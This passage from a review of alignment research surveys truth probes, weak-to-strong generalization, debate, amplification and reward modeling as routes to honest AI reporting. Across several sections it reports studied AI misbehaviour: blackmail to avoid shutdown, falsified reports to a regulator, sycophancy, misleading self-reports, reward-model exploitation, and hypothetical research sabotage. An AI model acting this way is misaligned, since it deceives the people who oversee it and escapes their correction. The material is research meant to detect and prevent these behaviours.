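The quirky models differ from the vault because Alice's labels already contradict Bob's rule, marking as false the sums that Bob would accept. The probe therefore never had to choose between the truth and Bob's beliefs using labels that fit both. In the vault, nobody can write the label that would contradict the viewer. Bob's mistakes were also a small change to what the models had learned earlier, since most of the experiments trained only a small set of added weights. In a comparison that left out the largest model, fine-tuning all the weights reduced the best method's recovery from 76 to 69 percent.

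### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Hard questions can differ from easy ones in subject or social setting as well as difficulty. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical judgments. They then tested each probe on the other kinds and on two new sets of lies.

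The first set contains sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. The researchers recorded the model's answers to science and mathematics questions. They then asked again with a short biography of an expert who favored a different answer, and kept the cases in which the model switched. Each of these cases is paired with an honest one, in which the same expert favors the model's original answer. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so a probe can't tell them apart by detecting agreement.

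In the expectation-inverted set, the model was prompted to pretend to be a dishonest person. False statements therefore count as honest, because the user asked for them, and true statements count as lies.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one domain | The same domain | Above 0.95 |
| Definitions | Empirical facts | 0.99 |
| Any of the five kinds of statement | Sycophantic or inverted lies | About 0.55 |
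| Sycophantic lies | Definitions | 0.60 |
| Inverted lies | The five kinds of statement | About 0.28 |
| All domains together | Each domain | Close to the best single-domain probe |

The sycophancy result counts against training a reporter on plain facts. The probes still failed when Ying and colleagues repeated the test using only questions that the model had first answered correctly. This restriction excluded cases where the model's original answer was wrong and its sycophantic "lie" could be true. On the remaining questions, a direction that tracked truth in every setting would have ranked the honest answers higher.

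On the inverted set, a low score can be a good result, because true statements there count as lies. A probe that followed the literal truth would rank the true statements higher and get an AUROC of 0, while one that followed the user's expectations would get 1. The vault's owner wants a probe that follows the literal truth. The probes scored about 0.55, so they did neither reliably. Training on the inverted set and testing on ordinary statements gave about 0.28, which is partway from chance (0.5) to a complete reversal (0).

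Training on every domain at once removed most of these failures. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model contains some directions that work across all the domains and others that work in only one or a few, and that a probe trained on one domain mixes them. This fits the evidence better than saying that models have a single representation of truth or that they have none. However, the joint probe was trained with labels for sycophantic and inverted lies, so its success shows that a suitable direction exists but not that someone with labels only for easy cases could find it. The labels in the inverted set also require the joint probe to count a true statement as a lie when the user asked for a falsehood, so it measures something closer to "as the user would expect" than to "true". Ying and colleagues warn that new types of deception may evade even broadly trained detectors.

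They found a measure that predicts which probes will transfer. It compares the directions of two probes, giving more weight to directions in which the test activations vary more. It explained 98 percent of the variation in transfer scores, while the ordinary measure of the angle between two directions explained 56 percent. But calculating it requires a probe already trained on the new domain, and training that probe requires the missing labels.

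Post-training, which turns a base model that predicts text into a chat assistant, made probes transfer less well to sycophantic lies. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of statement (all but the ethical ones) scored 0.74 on these lies in the base versions of two Llama models, but in the chat versions they scored 0.62 for the larger model and 0.59 for the smaller. Qwen models showed a similar drop only when the researchers penalized large probe weights more heavily. If this pattern is general, post-training makes sycophantic lies harder to detect with a probe trained on factual statements.

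Another result bears on whether these directions are knowledge in the 2021 report's sense of features that help the model predict. When Ying and colleagues pushed a smaller model's activations along domain-specific directions, its preference for correct answers over incorrect ones usually rose slightly, but pushing along the general direction slightly lowered it. The model may therefore not use the general direction to produce its answers, even though a probe can read it.

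### From one fact to several

Poulis and colleagues varied difficulty more directly. They wrote statements about the locations of cities and about arithmetic, adding steps at each level.

| Level | A true statement | What checking it takes |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | Paris is in France | One fact |
| F1 | Paris is not in Australia | One fact and a negation |
| F2 | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | Two facts |
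| F3 | Exactly 2 of these 2 cities are in France | Two facts, with little need to count |
| F4 | Exactly 2 of these 5 cities are in Germany | Counting over five cities |
| F5 | Of these 6 cities, exactly 2 are in Germany and 1 is in Greece | Two counts over six cities |
| A1 | 37 + 15 = 52 | One operation |
| A2 | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | Two operations |
| A3 | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 | Three operations |

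In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on F0 was nearly perfect on new F0 statements from layer 4 onward, but between layers 4 and 10 its AUROC on the negated statements was about 0. A probe at these layers may be detecting whether the city and the country go together, in which case it would score both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true. By the middle layers, the F0 probe handled negation well. A developer with only F0 labels would have seen excellent scores at all these layers, with no sign that some of the probes would rank negated statements backwards.

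Transfer to counting was weak even at layer 25. An F3 probe scored 0.57 on F4, hardly better than guessing, while a probe trained on F4 scored 0.82. Both tasks use cities from the same dataset, and the second score shows that a linear probe could read much of the information that the F3 probe missed. When list length was varied, F4-style tasks became harder to read as soon as there were three cities, when the model could no longer avoid counting.

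The arithmetic results are harder to interpret. A probe trained on A2 scored below 0.65 on A3. But with a prompt that asked whether the statement was correct, even a probe trained on A3 scored only 0.59 on A3. The model may not have computed the answers, or it may have represented them in a way that no linear probe can read. Poulis and colleagues didn't compare the probes with the models' outputs, which might have helped distinguish these explanations. The harder statements were also longer, and the largest model in the study had about 9 billion parameters.

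More flexible probes may recover some of what linear ones miss. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) trained several kinds of probe on trivia questions and tested them on two other datasets. A small neural network beat the linear probes in five of six comparisons, but it still lost accuracy on the new datasets. On Gemma-2-2b, its AUROC fell from 0.81 on trivia to 0.74 and 0.65. A probe that can compute more also has more ways to fit the labels without detecting truth.

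Probes detect more than wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers on the text alone, without the model's activations, to see how well surface features could explain the transfer scores of published probes. When trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on translations from Spanish, the text classifier got 49 percent right, no better than chance, while the published probes got 97 percent. But when the training data contained only "larger than" statements and the test data only "smaller than" statements, published probes got 7 and 55 percent right. Including both kinds of comparison in training meant that a probe could not succeed there by tracking only whether the first number was bigger.

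In real data, nobody may know which wrong answers to rule out. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, trained a probe on "larger than" statements and tested it on school mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. They added a note to each problem saying that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. They also tested methods on politicians' statements, where political leaning was a more prominent feature in the model than accuracy. No technique they tried was reliable, whether or not it used labels from easy cases, and combining techniques only partly helped. They argue that earlier evaluations were probably too optimistic because truth was the most prominent feature of the data.

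### Separating truth from belief

All these experiments used questions that people can answer, because the researchers needed the answers to score the probes. A model trained on human writing could represent both "this is true" and "well-informed people accept this", and the two agree for statements like "Paris is in France" or 37 + 15 = 52. A probe that transferred perfectly from F0 to F5 could therefore be reading either. Ying and colleagues' sycophancy set separates the truth from what one user believes, but not from what informed people believe.

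One way to pull them apart is to use beliefs that people have since abandoned. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, did this to find out whether a model that plays Darwin changes what it represents as true. They wrote statements that are false today but that the character would have accepted, such as that light travels through an invisible ether, and matched them with false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. They also wrote true statements of both kinds. Together these fill all four combinations of truth and belief:

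| | The character would accept it | The character would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| True today | Use for training, labeled true | Test only |
| False today | Test only | Use for training, labeled false |

Their statements would suit the training and test split in the table, though the split is not theirs. Truth and the character's beliefs agree on every training statement, so the labels fit a probe for either, but they disagree on every test statement. On the test statements, a probe for truth would get an AUROC of 1 and a probe for the character's beliefs would get 0.

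Sturgeon and colleagues instead trained their probes on an existing set of true and false statements. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B to play historical characters raised the characters' false beliefs by only 0.05, from about 0.38 to 0.43, so the model's representation of truth hardly changed. True statements that the characters would have accepted scored 0.86. Because the false beliefs scored well above 0 even before fine-tuning, the probe may partly reflect how plausible a claim sounds or how often people have written it down. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes could be tracking coherence or the likelihood of a statement instead of belief.

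Abandoned beliefs can't separate the truth from what people believe *now*. For that, researchers need facts that a model has worked out but that no text in its training data states. They could create some in a simulated vault:

1. Generate many nights and train a model to predict everything the sensors record, including the weight on the pedestal the next morning. Include written comments by viewers who see only the video.
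2. Train a probe to read whether the diamond is there, using only nights when the viewers are right.
3. Test it on two kinds of night when they are wrong. On some, a thief has taken the diamond behind a false picture. On others, the picture shows a staged theft and the diamond is safe.

If the test had only hidden thefts, a probe could score well by answering "gone" whenever anything looked unusual. Adding nights with staged thefts would lower that probe's score to about 0.5.

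The researchers would also need to train a second probe on correct labels from nights when the viewers are wrong, and test it on other nights of that kind. If it scored 0.5 too, the model might not represent where the diamond was, and the original probe's low score would not be evidence about generalization. A third probe, trained to predict the viewers' comments on those nights, would show whether the model represented their beliefs at all. If it didn't, the original probe could not have tracked those beliefs instead of the truth, and a high score would be easy to get. Finally, the researchers would have to choose the layer using only the nights when the viewers are right, because the vault's owner would have to choose it that way too.

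## Whether trained honesty extends past what graders can check

Developers more often train a model itself to answer well than fit a probe to it, and a whole network has enough capacity to become either a direct translator or a human simulator. To see which one training produces, researchers need to replace the undetectable theft with a question whose answer they know but keep out of the training data.

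### A weak teacher and a strong student

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small language model in place of the human labeler. (Collin Burns was also first author of the paper on CCS.) Their experiment had three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels for a task. This is the weak supervisor, and it still makes mistakes.
2. Have the supervisor label new examples, and fine-tune a much stronger model, the student, on those labels.
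3. Fine-tune another copy of the strong model on correct labels, to find out how well the student could have done.

The questions that the supervisor gets wrong stand in for the ones people can't label. The researchers measured the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor answers 60 percent of questions correctly, the student 72 percent, and the copy trained on correct labels 84 percent. The student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the copy. A student that gave exactly the same answers as its supervisor would also score 60 percent and recover none of it.

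The researchers used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. On 22 language datasets, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, students sometimes recovered over 40 percent when the supervisor was not much weaker than they were, but almost nothing when it was very weak. Results were worst for reward modeling, in which a model learns to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Students usually recovered only about 10 percent there, although this task is the closest of the three to how developers train assistants.

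An extra term in the training objective helped a great deal on the language datasets:

loss = (1 − *α*) × *D*(*f*, *w*) + *α* × *D*(*f*, *f̂*)

Here *f* is the student's probability for "yes", *w* is the supervisor's label, and *f̂* is the student's own answer, rounded to yes or no. *D* measures how far *f* is from a target. The second term rewards the student for being sure of its own answer even when the label disagrees. For the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, adding this term raised the median recovery from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent.

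This extra term is a regularizer of the general kind that Christiano and colleagues were looking for, since it depends on something other than the labels. But it makes the student more confident in whatever answer it already leans toward, which may be the answer a person would believe.

### Mistakes that are easy to copy

Burns and colleagues recognized the human simulator as a way their method could fail, and they found some imitation. Without the extra term, students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so the students must have copied some mistakes. In reward modeling with a large gap between student and supervisor, accuracy often peaked before the student finished its first pass through the training data, much as in the simple case that Oh and colleagues analyzed.

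Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, possibly only because one language model has trouble predicting another's mistakes. To test this, the researchers made imitation trivial by adding the supervisor's opinion to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The average recovery fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 without the confidence term, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with it.

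In another test, they flipped correct labels at random until the labels were only as accurate as a weak model's. The student became much more accurate than its labels. The predictability of mistakes can therefore matter more than their number, which fits Friedl and colleagues' theorem about learnable mistakes. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing will probably predict people's mistakes well, so the experiment with the added opinion may be a better guide to what happens when people do the labeling.

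The main experiments also had an advantage that the vault's owner lacks, because the strong models had read human writing that probably contained many similar questions with correct answers. The researchers avoided this in a test on images. AlexNet, an old image classifier that was right 56.6 percent of the time, labeled photographs for a stronger vision model whose earlier training had included no labels. The stronger model reached 64.2 percent against a ceiling of 74.9, recovering about 42 percent of the gap between AlexNet and the ceiling. Its earlier training without labels makes its knowledge more like the predictor's, although people can easily see whether a photograph shows a dog.

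Later theory helps explain such gains. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) shows in simple models that a student can learn a task's easy features from its teacher and supply the hard ones from its own earlier training. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers how a student that is right 60 percent of the time can reach 75 percent by learning from a teacher that is right 70 percent of the time. It attributes the gain to complementary knowledge, meaning that each model has learned things the other has not.

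Other work tries to limit what the student learns from weak labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error and concludes that developers should avoid training the student too long on these labels. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the strong model decides which questions need a weak label. This helped in experiments, but it relies on the strong model to judge its own knowledge.

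Some of a strong model's errors don't come from its weak supervisor. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) separates inherited mistakes from "blind-spot deception", in which the strong model is confidently wrong where the weak one was unsure. According to *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), earlier researchers found that strong models can appear aligned where a weak supervisor can judge them and misbehave where it can't, and that this gets worse as the gap in ability grows. "Deception" is a strong word for this pattern, since a model can show it without intending to deceive.

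### The hundred-dollar instruction

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) trained reward models to judge which of two responses followed an instruction better, with good labels for only some kinds of question. The researchers built 69 pairs of training and test sets, each an analogy for the step from tasks people can grade to tasks they can't.

Many of the results looked excellent. A model based on LLaMA-30B learned to judge answers to Python programming problems and then judged answers about US history with 84 percent accuracy. After training on easy visual puzzles, it scored 75 percent on much harder ones. (Chess was less encouraging. When Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on easy puzzles with correct solutions, the models did no better on the hardest puzzles than before.)

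Clymer and colleagues then wrote test questions to reveal what the models had learned. In a simplified example, the instruction is to name an animal that barks without using capitals, even though an answer in capitals would earn $100. The models often preferred the disobedient response. They also favored accurate answers when the instruction was to give inaccurate ones, and their preferences reflected common human misconceptions.

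A simple rule predicted these choices fairly well: pick the response to which the original language model assigns the higher probability. The trained model's choices matched this rule on 70 percent of test examples and were correct on only 66 percent. The model seemed to have learned something like "prefer what a typical helpful person on the internet would write", which usually coincides with following instructions. Larger models did better on ordinary changes of subject and difficulty but not, on average, on the questions designed to expose mistakes.

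The researchers collected 15 of the hardest pairs into a benchmark. The best method they tried, which used a direction in the model's activations instead of ordinary fine-tuning, still scored near or below chance on six of the 15. A developer who tested only easy-to-hard generalization could easily have missed the problem, because the wrong rule also works on hard questions.

### Describing a better evaluator

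The labels in these experiments contain no information about how good the labeler was. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* adds this information to the prompt and tests whether a model can behave well for a better evaluator than any used in its training. The test prompt describes an evaluator that never appeared in training, as a stand-in for the better one.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on political writing that ranged from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. Each training prompt described the political slant of whoever would evaluate the response. At test time, the prompts instead used the description "UNBIASED", which was new to the model. Another AI model judged the responses even-handed 64.8 percent of the time, compared with 49.8 percent when the training prompts had no descriptions and 49.4 percent when the descriptions were randomly shuffled.

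But before any fine-tuning, the model had scored 82.0 percent on the same test, so the descriptions prevented slightly less than half of the drop that the slanted data caused. The original model also refused more often than the fine-tuned ones, so its higher score was not purely an advantage. Still, the model could already write even-handedly, and the descriptions only helped preserve that ability.

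The other experiment used addition. A user offered an answer to a problem such as 4 + 5, and the model had to say whether it was correct. When the user was wrong, the model earned a reward of 1 for saying so and *s* for agreeing, with *s* between 0.5 and 1.5. The prompt gave the evaluator's "suggestibility" as a percentage, which ranged from 33 to 100 during training and was 0 in the test.

With this label, models wrongly agreed with the user 21.6 percent of the time on average, compared with 47.9 percent for models trained without labels. The 21.6 percent average combines six training runs in which the model learned to follow the label well and three in which it stayed about as sycophantic as the original model.

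The reward makes this test easier than it sounds. Because *s* averages 1, a model without labels gets the same average reward for agreeing with a wrong answer as for correcting it. A model that sees the labels can learn that honesty gets more reward whenever suggestibility is below about 67 percent. Training therefore included many evaluators who rewarded honesty, and the 0 percent label only extended that pattern.

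A reporter trained this way is a human simulator that can be told which human to simulate. That could be enough if developers could ask it to simulate someone who knows everything the predictor knows. But the model might interpret that description in terms of the evaluators in its training data, a possibility the paper's appendix discusses and leaves open. If the vault's reporter is told that the evaluator knows everything about the night, it might answer as the best-informed labeler in its training data would, perhaps an operator who knows all hundred software flaws but nothing about the transistors.

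### Answers a model withholds

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies models that already conceal things they know. Developers in China train language models to censor politically sensitive subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Two Qwen3 models often refused questions about these subjects or answered them falsely, but sometimes answered correctly, which suggests they knew the facts.

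The researchers chose 90 of these questions and used an uncensored model to compile more than 1,500 facts that good answers might include. They then fine-tuned the censored models on honesty about other subjects. In some training examples, the model answered honestly despite instructions to deceive, and in others it admitted to an earlier deception. The censored facts, which appeared nowhere in this training, stood in for facts that graders can't check.

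The smaller model improved most. Over ten answers to each question, it revealed 26 percent of the facts before honesty training and 73 percent after. The training data did not contain the missing facts, so they must have come from the model.

It is less clear that the model had learned to be honest. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and responses, also made the answers more truthful, though not by as much. Filling the prompt with unrelated conversations did too. Some of the improvement may have come from damaging the censorship rather than honesty carrying over to a new subject.

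Another effective method used no training. The researchers wrote the start of a document in which a "Chinese AI" dodges a question and an "Unbiased AI" is about to answer it, then had the model continue the text. Similar prompts also worked on much larger censored models, including DeepSeek-R1. The method gets true answers by having the model simulate a more candid speaker, so true answers alone don't show that a model is translating its own beliefs.

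The censored models could also classify their own answers as true or false almost as accurately as an uncensored model when the researchers presented those answers as another model's work. But when the researchers asked the smaller model directly whether its last response had been inaccurate, it said yes more often after true answers than after false ones. It gave misleading reports about itself even though it had the knowledge to report honestly. None of the techniques eliminated false answers.

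### Whose preferences a model follows

In all these experiments, the researchers looked for questions where the labels and the truth differ. As a stand-in for such questions, Højmark and colleagues tested o3 on cases they created, where a model's grader disagrees with the users or developers it is supposed to represent, so following the grader means defying them.

Teaching a model about the grader alone did not work, because in early trials models treated different authorities as if they agreed. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read invented documents saying that European law favored a certain way of writing loops. It inferred that the leadership must want to obey European law, and changed its code. The researchers therefore always taught a model about two parties with opposite preferences.

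To check the method, they trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. The test identified the right party in almost every comparison. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four sets of tasks. Its training seems to have only partly overcome the original model's leaning toward the grader.

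As in the promise-breaking task, the model's honesty depended on what it believed about the grader in a second test, where it faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. These beliefs made little difference early in the run but a large difference late in it. In the tests of coding style, models from late in the run clearly had a stronger tendency to follow the grader on short programming problems, but the effect was weaker and less certain on some longer tasks.

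The late model's honesty was therefore not a settled habit. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that a model fits its behavior to an evaluator. But it comes from a single training run, and the method changes the model it is meant to measure. The researchers did not broadly check whether reading the documents had other effects.

The result also makes good behavior in ordinary tests harder to interpret, because a model that follows its grader will be honest whenever honesty appears to be graded, as it does in most tests of honesty.

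### Reasons that carried over

Good behavior learned in training can also generalize to situations very different from those in training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional situations in which Anthropic's Claude models could reach a goal or avoid being shut down by doing something plainly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer.

The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted a temptation much like those in the tests. This lowered the average rate of bad behavior only from 22 to 15 percent. When the responses also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and nearly tripling the amount of data lowered it to about 1 percent.

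They got the same improvement with 3 million tokens of text instead of 85 million by using conversations in which the *user* faced a dilemma and the AI gave advice. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. The researchers had Claude rewrite each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate of bad behavior was 19 percent.

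Training on examples close to the test did not improve the model's behavior in separate automated audits, while training on the advice did. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training close to a test can therefore make misbehavior harder to detect without making it much rarer. Likewise, if a developer trained the vault's reporter on the same tricks used to test it, the reporter would score better but the test would become less useful.

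Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs also reduced the blackmail rate, from 65 to 19 percent. In experiments with a smaller model, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report an even more direct demonstration. They trained two models on documents about different sets of principles, then gave both the same alignment training, and the models ended up with different values.

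This result matters for ELK because models trained on the same labels generalized differently depending on the earlier documents. The documents served the purpose Christiano and colleagues wanted a regularizer to serve, which was to favor one rule over others that fit the later training equally well. It is unclear whether documents could make a model favor the direct translator, since they can describe honest reporting but can't identify which of the model's internal states correspond to the diamond.

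In these experiments, the test differs greatly from the training, but people can judge the model's behavior in both. For example, anyone who reads a transcript can see whether the AI is blackmailing someone. A model that had learned to do whatever a thoughtful reader of the constitution would approve of would score just as well as one that cared about the principles themselves.

### How far a checkable answer can stand in

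The experiments can be compared by asking who had the right answer.

| Study | Stand-in for the unlabeled case | Who could supply the right answer | What the behavior resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Questions a weaker model gets wrong | The people who labeled the datasets | Partly direct translation, but simulation when mistakes are easy to copy |
| Clymer and colleagues | New subjects, harder questions and trick instructions | Anyone who reads the instruction carefully | Often neither; closer to imitating internet text |
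| *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* | A better evaluator than any in training | People without the bias | Simulating a described evaluator |
| Casademunt and colleagues | Facts the model withholds | People who wrote about the events | Direct translation or simulating a frank speaker |
| Højmark and colleagues | A planted conflict between grader and developers | The researchers, who invented the conflict | Simulating the evaluator, increasingly over training |
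| Kutasov and colleagues | Temptations unlike the training data | Anyone who reads the transcript | Either |

In every row, some person could supply the right answer, so a model that simulated that person would pass, even on questions that its own labelers got wrong. Checkable answers are therefore better for rejecting a training method than for approving one. If honesty training fails to bring out a fact that the model has read in plain words, there is little reason to trust the training in the diamond case. Success is weaker evidence, because the model may have passed by imitating someone better informed than its labelers.

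A withheld answer is also easier to recover than an untranslated one. The censored models learned their facts from sentences and were later trained not to repeat them, so removing that suppression was enough to bring the facts back. The vault's predictor has no such suppression to remove. It has never described the theft in words, so a reporter has to learn to put it into words, and the Alpaca result is no evidence that ordinary fine-tuning would teach a reporter to translate. AlexNet's student is a better comparison because it had to connect unlabeled knowledge to human categories, and it recovered less than half of the gap.

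Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a model could do well on all their tasks by imitating human judgment. They suggest using tasks at which language models already beat people, such as predicting the next word. Researchers could show people the start of a passage with two possible continuations and ask which is real. They would train a reporter only on passages where people chose correctly, then test it on passages where most people chose wrongly. A human simulator would choose wrongly too, while a reporter that used the model's own predictions could be right. Researchers could check the answers against the original text instead of relying on human judgment.

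## Whether all scalable oversight rests on a generalization assumption

A critic can argue that scalable oversight also relies on generalization, though in a less obvious place. Oversight seems to offer an alternative to generalization, which might appeal to someone discouraged by these experiments. Leike presents the two as separate directions in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

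### The argument and its two readings

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An oversight scheme uses people's own judgment in only some of the cases that matter.
2. In the other cases, people rely on the system itself, or on trained models that help to evaluate it.
3. The way these models behave in the cases people judged does not settle how they behave in the rest.
4. So anyone who relies on the scheme assumes something about how the models generalize.

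The third premise is hard to deny, since many rules fit any finite set of labels. But the conclusion can be read in two ways, because it doesn't specify what people assume.

On the weak reading, scalable oversight methods rely on the assumption that new cases will go like the ones already checked. A factory that tests one light bulb in a hundred relies on the same assumption. On the strong reading, the methods rely on good behavior carrying over from cases people can judge to cases they can't. The vault's owner needs this strong assumption to cover a theft that people can't detect. A large random sample is good evidence for the weak assumption, but no sample of cases people can judge, however large, includes the cases they can't.

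The strong assumption concerns what people can judge, which is not quite the same as how difficult a task is. Radhakrishnan and colleagues suggested training AI on cryptography and relying on it for alignment research, hoping to avoid a jump in difficulty. But they would still need the strong assumption wherever nobody could evaluate the alignment research.

### Amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe a way to train an AI system, *X*, on questions too hard for the person training it, *H*:

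1. *H* breaks a question into smaller ones.
2. Copies of *X* answer the smaller questions, and *H* combines their answers.
3. Training teaches *X* to predict the combined answer directly.
4. *H* now has a better assistant, so the team can answer slightly harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

At first *X* answers at random, and *H* can answer only the easiest questions alone. *X* learns to answer those, which lets the team answer questions one step harder. In one of the paper's experiments, the task was to find where an item ends up after the same shuffle is applied up to 64 times. A team that can answer for 32 shuffles can answer for 64 by asking twice, starting the second time from the first answer.

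The method relies on generalization because *H* can't take part in every round. The researchers train another model, *H*′, to imitate how *H* splits questions and combines answers, and *H*′ then produces the training data for *X*. This saves a lot of labor. In the experiments, *H*′ learned from tens of thousands of examples, whereas ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions. But *H*′ has to respond as *H* would to answers from an *X* that keeps changing, so the researchers have to keep updating *H*′. The training questions also have to cover every smaller question that might come up. The finished *X* answers by itself, possibly by a method quite unlike the steps *H* approved.

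These are mostly weak assumptions. Someone could check whether *H* agrees with a random sample of the decisions that *H*′ made. The strong assumption is needed when a question has no parts that *H* can judge, as with facts that a network learned directly from its training data. *H* can then only pass the whole question to *X* and trust the answer. The experiments used a hand-written program in place of the person, so they can't show how often that would happen with real tasks.

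### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method in which two AI agents answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's win is the other's loss. In one example, the question is where the judge should go on vacation. One agent, Alice, proposes Alaska, and the other, Bob, proposes Bali. Without the judge having to think of either point, Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.

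Debate assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a short debate can settle a question that would take the judge far too long to settle alone. Suppose Alice states how many of the first 1,024 whole numbers are prime. Bob thinks she is wrong, so she has to give a separate count for each half of the range, and he picks a half where her count is wrong. After ten rounds, they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

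In Irving and colleagues' proposal, a model trained to predict human verdicts would judge most debates, and developers could compare its verdicts with people's on the same debates. When someone uses the finished system, it can state its answer without debating, on the assumption that training has made it honest. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that debate "is not designed as a solution to robustness issues".

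The one experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" shows how a judge can fail outside its training data. The judge was a small neural network that had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, as in its training. When an honest debater and a liar chose the pixels instead, the honest one won 88.9 percent of the time, but the remaining mistakes followed a new pattern. The judge's errors on random pixels had been fairly scattered, whereas the successful lies were concentrated on a few confusions, such as passing off a 5 as an 8. The liar had found weaknesses in the judge that its average accuracy on random pixels would not have revealed.

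Debate needs no strong assumption as long as the judge can correctly decide the last point in dispute. For questions where the judge can't, Irving and colleagues suggest rewarding an agent that admits ignorance and successfully defends the admission. People would then have no answer to rely on, so they wouldn't have to assume anything about it. But it is hard to know when this has worked, because if an agent should have admitted ignorance and its opponent can't convince the judge of that, the agent's answer looks like any other.

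### Recursive reward modeling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) starts with basic reward modeling, in which a person gives feedback on an agent's behavior, a reward model learns to predict that feedback, and the agent trains on the reward model's scores. In the recursive version, the person trains a first agent on a narrow task, then uses it to help evaluate a second agent with a broader task, and so on. To train an agent to write a fantasy novel, for example, the person might use earlier agents that summarize the plot, check the grammar and follow how the characters develop.

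The reward model saves people from judging everything the agent does, so it has to be accurate about behavior that nobody has rated. Leike and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that the method works if people provide the right data and "the reward model generalizes correctly". They reproduce a result from Atari games in which the reward model failed to generalize correctly. Researchers trained a reward model, stopped updating it and used it to train a new agent. The agent learned to exploit the model's mistakes, so the model's scores went up while the game score collapsed. People can correct such mistakes by continuing to give feedback during training, provided they notice them.

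Errors may also build up through the recursion. Suppose the first agent's evaluations are wrong 1 percent of the time. If each agent doubles the error rate of the one before, the sixth will be wrong 32 percent of the time. If each passes on only half of the earlier errors and adds 1 percentage point of its own, the rate stays below 2 percent. Leike and colleagues leave open which case is more realistic. They argue that if errors stay bounded, people can justify the whole chain with an argument like mathematical induction, by showing that each step follows from the last.

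An argument of that kind would avoid the strong assumption, because at each stage a person with help can judge the new agent, so no agent has to generalize good behavior to cases its evaluators can't judge. But the help has to cover everything that matters. If no helper checks some aspect of the novel, training may push that aspect in any direction. The person also does a smaller share of the evaluation with each added agent.

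### A safety case built on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, sets out in some detail what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The setting here is a hypothetical AI company that uses an agent to do AI research, and the main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by faking results. The agent works in an offline data center for perhaps 12 hours, sends back something like a research paper, and is then reset.

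The argument rests on four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as it can be played.
2. An agent that plays that well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. The share of wrong answers stays small while the company uses the agent.
4. An agent with that error rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

The critic's argument still applies to this sketch, because the judge in the debates is a model that simulates human judges, and the company has to trust that model on debates no person has read. The company no longer has to trust the agent on cases nobody evaluates, because debate evaluates every answer and action, even during deployment. The company also keeps retraining the agent on the results, and accepts a paper only if it survives several further debates.

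Buhl and colleagues divide this trust into two parts. The simulation must not differ systematically from the people it imitates, and those people must not be systematically wrong about the world. For the second part, they propose holding trial debates in fields like mathematics, where researchers can compare the verdicts with known answers. They note that this evidence might fail because accuracy in such fields may not carry over to fields where nobody can check the answers. The evidence therefore depends on the strong assumption, applied to human judges instead of AI systems. They expect getting good human judgments to be among the hardest parts of the case.

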